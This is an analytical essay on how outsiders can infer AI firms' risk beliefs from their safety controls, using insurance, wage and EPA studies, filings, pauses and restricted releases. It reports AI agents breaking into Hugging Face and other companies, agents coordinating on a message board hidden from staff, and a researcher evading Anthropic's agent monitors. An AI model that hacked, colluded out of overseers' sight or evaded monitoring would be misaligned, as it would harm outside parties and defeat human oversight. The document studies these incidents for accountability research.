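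If the leaders of an AI firm treat probabilities as these households did, they might adopt a control that seems to make sense only at a probability of 8% or more while believing the true figure is 2%. A board that employs people to work out the odds might exaggerate less than a household choosing car insurance. But the exaggeration was proportionally greatest for the rarest events, and a firm's estimate for a catastrophe may well be below 1%, a range in which the households had few risks.

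#### A wrong belief or an exaggerated one

People may treat a 2% chance as 8% for two reasons. They may believe it is 8%, which economists call risk misperception, or they may know it is 2% but give it four times as much weight in their decisions, which is called probability weighting. The distinction hardly matters to an insurer, since both kinds of customer pay the same premium, but it matters a great deal when inferring a firm's risk estimate from its controls. If the firm's leaders believe the risk is 8%, an outsider who infers 8% has correctly found their private estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. If they believe it is 2% and overweight it, the outsider's answer is four times too high.

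Barseghyan and colleagues could not tell whether insurance buyers misjudged the odds of a loss or knew the odds and gave them too much weight. A laboratory experiment can separate the two, because someone who is told the chance is 3% and acts as though it were 7% is not misinformed. Nobody can tell an AI firm the true odds of a disaster, so its controls could reflect either a high estimate of the risk or extra weight on a lower one.

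In a companion paper, *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) propose a way to use data from outside the laboratory to tell probability weighting apart from mistaken beliefs about risk. They consider households that face two possible losses. In the usual theory of probability weighting, people exaggerate the chance of whichever outcome would be worst and give less weight to milder ones. When people have mistaken beliefs, their error about the chance of each loss does not depend on which loss is worse.

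If each loss has a 9.1% chance of happening, then under the paper's formula a household that misperceives risk treats both losses as 14.7% likely. A household that weights probabilities gives a weight of 14.7% to the loss with the larger deductible and 4.2% to the other. Raising one deductible above the other makes that loss count more than three times as much as the other, so the household tends to keep the two deductibles equal. Among 5,000 simulated buyers, the correlation between the two deductibles was 0.70 with probability weighting and 0.05 with mistaken beliefs.

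The researchers tested this only on simulated buyers. To test it on AI firms, they would need firms that repeatedly chose how much of two separate losses to bear, at prices an outsider could see. Even so, the paper shows that beliefs can produce a distinctive pattern in choices, though the purchase of a single safeguard does not reveal it.

### What dangerous jobs pay

Many of the harms that worry people about AI are deaths, which have no market price. *Valuing Life* explains why safety regulators need one anyway. They can compare projects by their cost per life saved, but that only rules out the worst ones, and someone still has to decide how much to spend. Parman (2017), in *Regulation of Markets*, lists the main ways to value a life: add up a person's lifetime earnings, ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk, or infer what they would pay from their choices.

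Economists often apply the third approach to wages. Two jobs might be identical except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more. If 10,000 people take the riskier job, together they earn an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, about the figure that American agencies use. This is a price for small risks spread over many people, not the amount that one worker would accept in exchange for certain death.

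The calculation assumes that the workers know how dangerous the job is. If they think the extra risk is 1 in 5,000, the same $1,000 implies that they value a statistical life at only $5 million. If they have never heard of the danger, we can't infer from their wages how they value their lives. But someone who already knew that these workers valued a statistical life at $10 million could infer their beliefs about the risk from their pay. A premium of $2,000 would mean that they thought the extra risk was 1 in 5,000. Inferring an AI firm's risk estimates from its internal controls works the same way, except that nobody knows the firm's equivalent of the $10 million.

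### Officials who published their estimates

Government agencies resemble AI firms more than households do, because they are organisations that make decisions about harm to other people. McFadden's *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1976) developed a method for inferring an organisation's decision rule from what it does. He applied it to the California Division of Highways to test how the agency weighed costs and benefits when choosing freeway routes, and whether politics influenced its choices. The method finds a rule that the organisation behaves *as if* it were following, which need not be one anyone there would recognise. Similarly, the probability implied by an AI firm's control may not be one that any of its executives holds.

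*The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) draws on unusually useful evidence, because the law required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits, and the agency published its estimates of both. Between 1975 and 1989, the EPA reviewed 19 food pesticides that caused cancer in laboratory animals. It made a separate decision for each crop on which a pesticide was used, and banned 96 of the 245 uses.

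The researchers estimated how the probability of a ban changed with the cancer risk and with the money farmers would lose. For workers who apply pesticides, preventing one more cancer case made a ban more likely by the same amount as lowering farmers' losses by $35 million, so the agency acted as though avoiding that case was worth $35 million. For people who eat traces of pesticide in their food, the figure was $60,000.

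Cropper and colleagues suggest several reasons for the nearly 600-fold gap. Officials may have placed more value on protecting workers, because each worker faced a much larger risk than each consumer and the workers were few enough that they may have seemed like identifiable victims. Officials may also have believed that the estimates for food were too high, because those estimates assumed that farmers used the pesticide on every acre of the crop and that residues reached the legal maximum. For this belief to explain the whole gap, officials would have had to think the food estimates were nearly 600 times too high compared with those for workers.

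The case shows how badly an outsider could misjudge the officials' beliefs. Adjusted for inflation, $35 million in 1986 is roughly $100 million today. Suppose the outsider had not seen the EPA's risk estimates and assumed that it valued each cancer avoided at $10 million in today's money. The outsider would have concluded that officials thought spraying pesticides was about ten times as dangerous as their published figures implied, and that eating the residues was less than a fiftieth as dangerous as those figures implied. The second conclusion might be partly right, if officials did distrust the food estimates. The first would probably be wrong, because the outsider would have underestimated how much officials valued preventing cancers from spraying.

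The two figures are also imprecise. Depending on the version of the model, the standard error of the estimate for workers was between $14 million and $21 million, and the effect of food risks was statistically significant in only one of three versions. These estimates came from 242 usable decisions by one agency under one law. An outsider with four or five decisions by an AI firm should expect a far wider margin of error.

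#### Cheap bans and fixed limits

The EPA banned the fungicide captan on 44 fruits and vegetables even though the estimated risks were tiny. The estimated benefits of using it were also negligible, so banning it meant giving up almost nothing. When an AI firm gives up a feature that few customers wanted, the decision is likewise very weak evidence of how dangerous its leaders thought the feature was.

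Cropper and colleagues also tested whether regulators follow "bright lines", banning anything above one level of risk and allowing anything below another, whatever the cost. A model in which regulators continuously balance risks against costs fitted the data just as well. Safety frameworks at AI firms are written as bright lines. A firm that follows its framework strictly will impose a safeguard whenever a model crosses a capability threshold, even if its leaders think the safeguard is poor value in that case. The safeguard is then evidence of which side of the threshold they believe the model is on. If they instead treat the threshold as a guide and weigh costs case by case, as the EPA seems to have done, the safeguard's cost is also evidence of how large they think the risk is.

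Legal requirements are also an imperfect guide to how officials decide. *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (1996) notes that only two American environmental statutes require regulators to balance costs against benefits, and examines whether the EPA also did so under other laws. According to a *Resources* article of the same title, the study added 39 asbestos rules and 40 rules on air pollutants to the 245 pesticide decisions. The researchers included only substances that cause cancer because only those had numerical estimates of the lives at risk.

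#### Pressure and second thoughts

The agency was also much more likely to issue a ban when environmental groups sent in comments, and less likely when growers did. Politics influenced California's rail planners too. *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure* compares their proposed route for the state's high-speed railway, which voters approved in 2008, with other routes they could have drawn. It finds that the planners cared strongly about winning votes. Without that motive, the best design would have put the stations nearer to the centres of dense cities, where voters were harder to sway. The researchers could make this comparison because they could work out which routes the planners had passed over. An outsider can do something similar for an AI firm by listing the other controls the firm could have bought for the same money.

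In a related article, Cropper, Evans and colleagues report that the EPA reversed 39% of its proposed bans and 16% of its proposals to let a use continue. For the pesticide DBCP, it proposed to ban one use and ended up banning all twelve. If the researchers had studied the proposals instead of the final decisions, they would have estimated the price of a cancer case partly from bans that never happened. For the same reason, a pause that an AI firm has promised should not count as one that it has carried out.

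### What AI firms can supply

The insurance and pesticide studies worked as well as they did because the researchers could see several things that outsiders seldom see at an AI firm.

| | Car insurance | Pesticides | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | 105,800 policies | 245 decisions | A few large halts, each under different conditions |
| Cost of more safety | Quoted by the insurer | Estimated by the EPA for many crops | Seldom published |
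| Chance of loss | Estimated from past claims | Estimated from animal tests and exposure | On record for small incidents, unknown for catastrophes |
| Options refused | Listed on the menu | Uses that the EPA left legal | Mostly confidential |

Costs are the easiest of the missing figures to estimate. OpenAI did not say how much its August halt cost, but an outsider could make a rough estimate from the number of idle chips and the price of renting similar ones. Other controls, such as extra security staff, also have market prices.

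The shortage of similar choices is harder to overcome. AI firms make some safety decisions every day, such as which software changes to hold back for a second check. Someone with access to a firm's records could analyse these decisions much as Cohen and Einav analysed deductibles. But the analysis would cover only bugs and outages, and leaders who worry little about those may still greatly fear a catastrophe.

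The missing loss rates are less of a problem than they seem. Cohen and Einav needed them to measure attitudes to risk. An outsider trying to infer a firm's risk estimate needs to know its attitude to risk instead, and can look for evidence of it in how the firm handles dangers whose odds are well known. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory pays $1 million a year for equipment that removes a 1% annual chance of a $50 million fire. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so its leaders are paying twice that. If they are equally cautious about a break-out, their $200 million delay implies a probability of at least 2%, rather than the 4% it would imply if they paid no more than the expected loss.

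This correction would also remove some of the exaggeration that Barseghyan and colleagues found, if the leaders exaggerate both risks by the same factor. But the households multiplied a 2% risk by four and a 10% risk by only 1.6. A $50 million fire would also do little harm to a firm worth $25 billion, while a $20 billion accident would nearly destroy it, and Cohen and Einav did not claim to know how attitudes to small losses carry over to large ones. The comparison would be more convincing with a known danger large enough to threaten the company, if the firm faces one.

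## Building a dated record of a firm's controls

The economists who studied deductibles and pesticides had an insurer's or an agency's files. Nobody keeps such a file on an AI firm, so an outsider has to build one from documents written for other purposes. Each entry needs a date, because a control is evidence of what the firm's leaders believed when they adopted it. A filter installed a week after an accident is weaker evidence of their earlier fears than the same filter installed a year before the accident.

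### Where to look

The main sources differ in how late they arrive and in whether anyone outside the firm has checked them.

| Source | What it shows | How late it arrives | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and its change log | What the firm has promised to do | At once, often before the control exists | Mostly the firm |
| System card | Tests and safeguards for one model | At release, often after weeks or months of internal use | The firm, sometimes with outside testers |
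| Risk report | Safeguards in use, and lapses | One to seven months | The firm, sometimes an outside reviewer |
| Securities filing | Risks to investors, past incidents, large commitments | Months for a first filing, then quarterly | Lawyers, auditors and the regulator's staff |
| Job listing | Controls the firm means to staff | Often before the control exists | Nobody |
| Court record | Conduct that a dispute brings into the open | Months or years | The opposing side and the judge |
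| Outside evaluator's report | Whether a control works | Weeks or months | The evaluator, within the access the firm allows |
| Staff statement | Disagreement, and practices nobody has published | Days | Nobody |

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is a convenient starting point for recording safety frameworks. It compares the frameworks of twelve developers. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only eight set conditions for halting development. When a firm leaves out a condition that most of its rivals have adopted, the omission is also worth recording, since the firm may have considered the condition and rejected it.

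Firms change their frameworks, and their change logs don't always make the changes obvious. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that Anthropic's original policy let the company revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. In October 2024, Anthropic released a new version that replaced some numerical limits with more qualitative ones. Within a week, SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays the harsher accusation that Anthropic dropped some promises, including one to plan for pauses, without openly acknowledging it. An outsider can settle such disputes only by saving every version and comparing them line by line.

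A system card describes a new model's tests and safeguards, and the developer publishes it with the model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the company publishes a system card with each release, a risk report every three to six months, and separate reports on particular problems in between. The August 2026 risk report covered February to mid-July and came out on 14 August, so outsiders could have waited six months to learn of a February event.

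Outside reviews take longer still, and their value depends on what the reviewer saw. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October, more than two months after the report. The reviewers worked only from the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the company supplied an unredacted report and other materials. Unlike these two reviews, a third outside check tested a control in operation. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents and got past the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR thought current models would find this very hard.

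Court records take time to appear, but the opposing party has every reason to challenge the claims in them. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Whoever wins, the case is good evidence that the restriction existed and that Anthropic kept it when doing so became expensive.

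Staff statements and job listings arrive much sooner. The researcher who left Anthropic in September, whom the Associated Press (2026) named as Jacob Coxon, gave outsiders a view of internal disagreement weeks before the company's lawyers published theirs. But someone who resigns in protest is unlikely to hold the same opinion as the people who stayed, and a control reflects the leaders' opinion. A job listing shows an intention, but the firm may never fill the post. The firm will usually take the listing down, so the outsider should keep a copy.

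### Filling in one entry

A useful entry records when the firm announced the control and when it took effect, what it covers, what it costs, what prompted it, whether the firm can reverse it, and whether anyone obliged the firm to adopt it. The cost is *C* in the earlier calculation, the scope helps estimate *e* (the share of the risk removed), and an obligation adds to *B*. A control that is easy to reverse commits the firm to less, so the firm need not be as worried to adopt it. A useful entry also gives the source and its date, so that later readers can tell what outsiders knew at the time.

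The table lists these details for Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with building a biological weapon.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Announced | May 2025 |
| In force | May 2025 on released models, but only from April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test models |
| Scope | Requests for help with biological weapons |
| Cost | More computing, and more refusals of harmless requests |
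| Trigger | Probably the weapons threshold in Anthropic's safety framework |
| Reversible? | Easily, since one setting turned the filters off |
| Obliged? | At first only by its own policy, though California's SB 53 now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish |
| Source | Risk report of 14 August 2026, for the contractor platforms |

The trigger is inferred from the framework in force at the time, which required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. For the cost, Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026) relays figures that Anthropic posted in January. Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) by about 95%, but they also raised costs and led to more refusals. An outsider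 would still have to put a dollar value on both.

The dates a control started and stopped being in force are the most revealing part of its entry. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, explains that a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered models over eleven months. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without screening that could stop even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic worries about. Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts, and that model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of those, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards.

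An outsider relying on the May 2025 announcement would have recorded a working control and been wrong about 133 million exchanges. The gap matters greatly for public safety, but less for working out what Anthropic's leaders believed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on that report, the company had not noticed the gap earlier. If so, the calculation should use the fuller protection its leaders thought they were getting. The gap is still weak evidence that they were not very frightened, because leaders who feared a bioweapon above all else would probably have made sure somebody checked.

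### Safeguards that are off inside the laboratory

Some gaps are deliberate. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), published in October, reports remarks that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the AI policy think tank GovAI, made to reporters in Washington on 29 September 2026. Chan said that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents, but he did not name any. He also suspected that the safety tests firms publish don't represent the conditions in which the firms use their models.

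Chan and Manning don't work for a developer, but developers have confirmed part of what they said. According to Gioino, OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left safeguards off during a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that when its models hacked three companies, they lacked the monitoring and classifiers that protect its public versions. These admissions concern tests, so they don't show how often safeguards are missing from a laboratory's everyday work.

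Firms have a reason to turn safeguards off in a test, because a filter that blocks every dangerous answer keeps testers from learning what the model could do without it. Several frameworks promise this kind of unrestricted testing, so a missing filter may itself be part of a precaution. The control that matters is then the barrier between the model and the outside world. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in the July incidents, its models reached the internet because a third party had misconfigured the test environment. An entry for such a test should list the missing filter and the barrier meant to replace it, with a date for each.

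The same post shows that controls can also take effect before they are announced. On 31 August Anthropic announced changes it had made over the previous month, so some had been in force for weeks before outsiders heard of them. The trigger is clearer than usual because the company named the July incidents. But a firm that tightens its security after a break-in may only have learned that break-ins happen, so its new controls are weak evidence of what it believed in June.

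For each control, the outsider should check whether it applies to employees, contractors and automated agents as well as to customers. If the documents don't make this clear, the outsider should mark the control "announced" and leave the date in force blank. Otherwise a firm that publishes many promises will look more worried than one that runs the same controls without announcing them. If leaders knowingly leave a safeguard off during ordinary internal work, the outsider should record it as a refused control.

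### Reading the edits

Firms repeat much of their paperwork from year to year, and a lawyer or manager who copies a paragraph forward may not have thought about it. Someone has to decide to change a paragraph, so an edit can be better evidence of what a firm has recently learned than the unchanged text around it.

In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) tested this idea on the quarterly and annual reports that American companies filed between 1995 and 2014. They measured how closely the wording of each report resembled that of the company's earlier report. They then simulated buying shares in companies whose wording had barely changed and shorting, or betting against, those whose wording had changed a lot.

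Over the following year, the portfolio earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month more than standard risk models predict, or up to 7% a year. When the researchers looked only at the risk factors section, where companies list what might go wrong, the figure rose to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year. That estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.5% to 3.2% a month. The edits also predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies.

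Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, but they did months later, when newspapers reported the bad news. This suggests that investors had not compared one year's text with the last. In one of the study's examples, Baxter, a maker of medical products, said in its 2008 report that it might need to record "additional charges" for one of its infusion pumps. A year later it wrote of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", and it used the word "recall" 50% more often. Investors ignored the new wording in February 2010. That spring, regulators tightened the rules on such pumps and ordered a recall, and Baxter's shares lost more than a fifth of their value within two weeks.

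The study doesn't measure what managers believed, but edits probably wouldn't predict later trouble unless the people making them often knew something about it. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that lawsuits are part of the reason, because shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company left out. An edit may therefore mark when a danger became too likely for the lawyers to omit, which is close to what the outsider wants to know. However, these findings are averages over thousands of reports, and many individual edits mean nothing.

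AI firms have not been publishing for long enough to settle on standard wording, so their edits are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as "very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August raised the rating to "low". By itself, "low" could mean almost any small probability, but the change suggests that Anthropic had become more worried. But the August report renamed the threat from "Sabotage" to "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". If the new name covers more kinds of failure, the rating could have risen without anyone changing their mind. The August report also lists changes to the company's safety framework, including new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, which a reader should check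 before comparing any ratings that depend on them.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026, nearly five months after the company submitted a confidential draft. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages list risks.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. This more than fourfold difference doesn't measure how much each company worried about its risks, partly because Meta filed in 2012 and company reports have been getting longer for decades. The average annual report grew about sixfold between 1995 and 2014. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose products aren't expected to threaten civilisation, filed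 much more recently than Meta and used 50,400 words.

The filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" attracted more attention than any other passage. The full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), is more guarded than the headlines. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", both inside the company and by outsiders, and that advanced AI "could" pose these risks if developers fail to use appropriate safeguards. It does not say whether its board shares the concern, or how likely it thinks the safeguards are to fail. The sentence would be true whether the directors put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million or one in five. Dario Amodei's public estimate, as Nolan notes, is between 10% and 25%.

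Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, complained about this in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He observes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most problems with its models' behaviour as ordinary. He thinks Anthropic wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and is playing down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety. Mills, by contrast, calls the filing "unusually candid".

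Mills and Mowshowitz may both be right, since Mills compares the prospectus with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Mowshowitz's comparison is better for inferring beliefs, because the same leaders are responsible for both sets of statements. If those leaders speak more calmly to investors than to everyone else, at least one audience is getting a distorted version, though we can't tell which from the contrast alone.

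#### Why the law makes warnings careful and vague

Anthropic's officers and directors sign the prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them about something important. The company therefore has a reason to check every fact, and also to list every danger it can think of, because shareholders are far more likely to sue over a missing warning than an unnecessary one. A risk that the directors consider remote can appear beside one that worries them seriously, in much the same language. Worried and unworried firms would both include general warnings of this kind, so the warnings have a likelihood ratio close to one.

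Securities law is also concerned with what investors might lose. The State of AI predicted before the filing that lawyers would translate catastrophic risk into harm to the company's reputation, new regulation and legal liability. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, found that the filing largely did this, presenting rogue agents and lost jobs as possible costs to Anthropic. A passage about the limits of insurance follows the same pattern. Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which gives it a reason to word future statements carefully.

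Specific statements about the past are more useful, because a false one would be easy to disprove. Anthropic discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. It says people have already got around its safeguards, and that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research. Each can go into the record as a dated fact about a control or its failure, without the adjectives around it.

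On Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus also says that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its development alone, because it thinks a slowdown would do no good unless the whole industry joined. This apparent refusal belongs in the record with its stated reason, because expecting rivals to carry on makes *e* small.

Later versions of the filing may be more informative than the first. Anthropic amended it on 2 November, and Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a report that the amendment added financial results through September. Earlier versions should be available too. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The draft of 1 June predates Anthropic's disclosure of the July break-ins, so comparing it with the October text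 would show which warnings the company added or strengthened afterwards. Some of those edits will answer questions from the SEC's staff, and an outsider should set them aside before treating the rest as signs of growing concern.

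## Reading pauses, review gates and restricted releases

Controls that stop work are usually the most expensive in a firm's record, so they can support the highest minimum estimate of the risk its leaders perceive. The best-documented one is OpenAI's halt of August 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company had never before paused any of its AI development over safety.

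### What stopped and what carried on

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also got into four services that the company has not named. According to Forlini, OpenAI staff told a security conference on 5 August that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that no employee knew about.

OpenAI responded by stopping several kinds of work at different times. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of new test results, it also concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the July break-in. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's posts.

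| Work | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running advanced models that could execute code or reach the internet, in research | Straight after the July incident | Job by job, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | For two weeks after the incident | By 18 August, on a smaller scale |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | By 7 August | As each job met the rules |
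| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | During August | Still on hold on 1 September |

Work on products for customers never stopped.

The company also added a permanent control. Software now checks the internal activity of its more capable models while they train or use tools, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these raise the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are supposed to pause the job. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it watches. (Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it through training.)

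### A billion dollars for two percentage points

Experts told Fortune that the investigation of the July hack probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. This is the nearest outside figure for the cost of the halt, but it covers only the investigation. The halt almost certainly cost much more, because it delayed a major product and kept engineers busy rebuilding systems. Idle chips may have added less than expected, since the company could reassign them to other projects.

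Suppose the whole episode cost $1 billion and brought no benefits apart from safety. By the inequality introduced earlier, it was worth the cost only if it lowered the company's expected loss by at least $1 billion. If the leaders feared an accident that would cost OpenAI $50 billion, they must have expected to cut its probability by at least 2 percentage points. If they feared a $500 billion accident, a cut of 0.2 percentage points would have been enough. OpenAI is reportedly worth $852 billion, so it could lose either sum.

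These figures are cuts in risk, which correspond to *p·e* in the inequality. The leaders might have expected the risk of a $50 billion accident to fall from 2% to zero, or from 10% to 8%. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how well the leaders expected the new safeguards to work.

On 1 September, OpenAI published results from tests that gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Leaders who trusted this result would think they had removed nearly all of this particular danger, but the calculation depends on what they expected when they ordered the halt, before the results were published.

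The assumed $1 billion also covers two separate controls. OpenAI could have installed its new safeguards while training continued, so stopping training added safety only during the changeover. Suppose OpenAI spent $400 million on the safeguards and $600 million on stopping, and the changeover would have taken four weeks. To justify the $600 million, the leaders would need to have seen at least a 1.2% chance of a $50 billion accident in those four weeks alone, which would add up to about 15% over a year. They may have believed that after July, but it seems at least as likely that stopping cost less than $600 million or made the changeover much faster.

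The monitoring is easier to interpret because OpenAI has to keep paying for it. If the company spends $2 billion a year on the inference it monitors, the monitoring costs about $400 million. That is worth it if it lowers the annual chance of a $50 billion accident by at least 0.8 percentage points. If OpenAI later relaxed the monitoring without finding a cheaper substitute, that would probably mean its leaders had become less worried.

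Before July, the company had monitored only the work it considered most dangerous. It may never have considered wider monitoring, given that it missed its agents' message board for months. We therefore can't treat the missing monitoring as a refused control and infer that the leaders' earlier estimate of the avoidable risk was below 0.8 points a year.

### The promise to pause

OpenAI may have paused simply because it had said it would. Forlini reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the critical level, and Axios also describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

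OpenAI had strong reasons to keep that commitment apart from the fear of an accident. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and OpenAI's own researchers would have noticed a breach. If its leaders valued keeping the commitment at $800 million, the fear of an accident has to explain only the other $200 million. The implied reduction in the probability of a $50 billion accident then falls from 2 percentage points to 0.4.

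The promise itself is weak evidence of what the leaders believed in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were theoretical. It is easy to promise to stop at a point that seems far away.

But OpenAI did more than the framework required. It restricted its models' access to code and the internet straight after the July incident, before it had concluded anything about Astra. Its new monitoring also covers every model at least as capable as Sol, which it had rated "high", not "critical". These extra measures are better evidence of worry than the part of the pause that the framework required, though almost any company would have tightened its security after such an embarrassing break-in.

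The leaders also had some choice about when to declare that Astra might be critical. They did so on preliminary evidence, and the company did not confirm the rating until 1 September. If they had wanted to keep training, they could have asked for another three weeks of tests. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that if crossing a threshold forces a firm to pause, the firm has a reason not to admit crossing it. OpenAI's early admission suggests that its leaders thought waiting would be dangerous, or feared the consequences if outsiders learned that they had waited.

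Other pressures were building at the same time. A report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) mentions efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Several senior people in safety and ethics had also recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Keeping them benefited the company, so it belongs in *B*. The prospect of their leaving is also indirect evidence about risk, because researchers who would quit over safety presumably think the danger is serious, even if the chief executive doesn't.

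Four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said that, despite its own models' break-ins, it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its August risk report. It argued that these safeguards already prevented the behaviour that would call for a pause. If Anthropic's leaders believed this, they could have been as worried as OpenAI's about an unprotected model and still have seen little to gain from stopping, so the decision not to pause does not show that they were less worried about AI.

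### Safeguards at "reasonable costs"

A firm can also pass a gate by installing the required safeguards. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted safeguards into these levels at the time. ASL-3 combined the company's bioweapon filters with security to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

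Anthropic did not claim to know that its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

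Activating ASL-3 is therefore evidence that the leaders were unsure whether Claude was dangerous, not that they had concluded it was. Leaders who thought there was a 10% chance that their model could help an amateur build a weapon might activate the same safeguards as leaders who thought the chance was 90%.

The cost of the safeguards doesn't narrow down the leaders' risk estimate much. Anthropic says it introduced them "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", which implies that even a low estimate could have justified them. If the safeguards cost $50 million a year and the leaders feared a $20 billion loss, lowering the annual risk of that loss by a quarter of a percentage point would have been enough to justify the cost.

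Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. According to its list of policy versions, a new version took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company announced ASL-3. The security part of the standard had previously covered theft by employees in general. The new version excluded employees who already had access to systems that process the weights, and outsiders could not tell how many employees that was.

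Anthropic called the change minor, arguing that stolen weights contributed little to the main danger, which was amateurs using Claude to make weapons. In the inequality, this means protection against insiders had a small *e*, so a company could decline to pay for it with almost any level of fear about bioweapons. The timing suggests that Anthropic may instead have been unable to meet the old standard in time and unwilling to delay the launch. If a delay would have cost $200 million and the leaders feared a $20 billion loss, they must have thought that protection against these insiders would lower the risk by less than 1 percentage point.

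The two explanations are hard to tell apart without the company's internal security assessments. Either way, someone who recorded only the 22 May announcement would have missed the part of the standard that Anthropic chose not to keep.

### Limited access to Mythos and Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, available only to selected organisations. Its leaders may have feared what criminals would do with the model, but a company short of chips would also have to limit access to a large model, and describing a model as too dangerous to sell attracts publicity.

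A likelihood ratio shows how much these other explanations weaken the evidence. Suppose a firm that fears misuse would restrict a model like Mythos 90% of the time, and a firm that doesn't would restrict it 60% of the time, because chips are scarce or the restriction helps its marketing. The ratio is 90% divided by 60%, or 1.5. An outsider who began with a 50% estimate that the leaders seriously feared misuse should raise it only to 60%.

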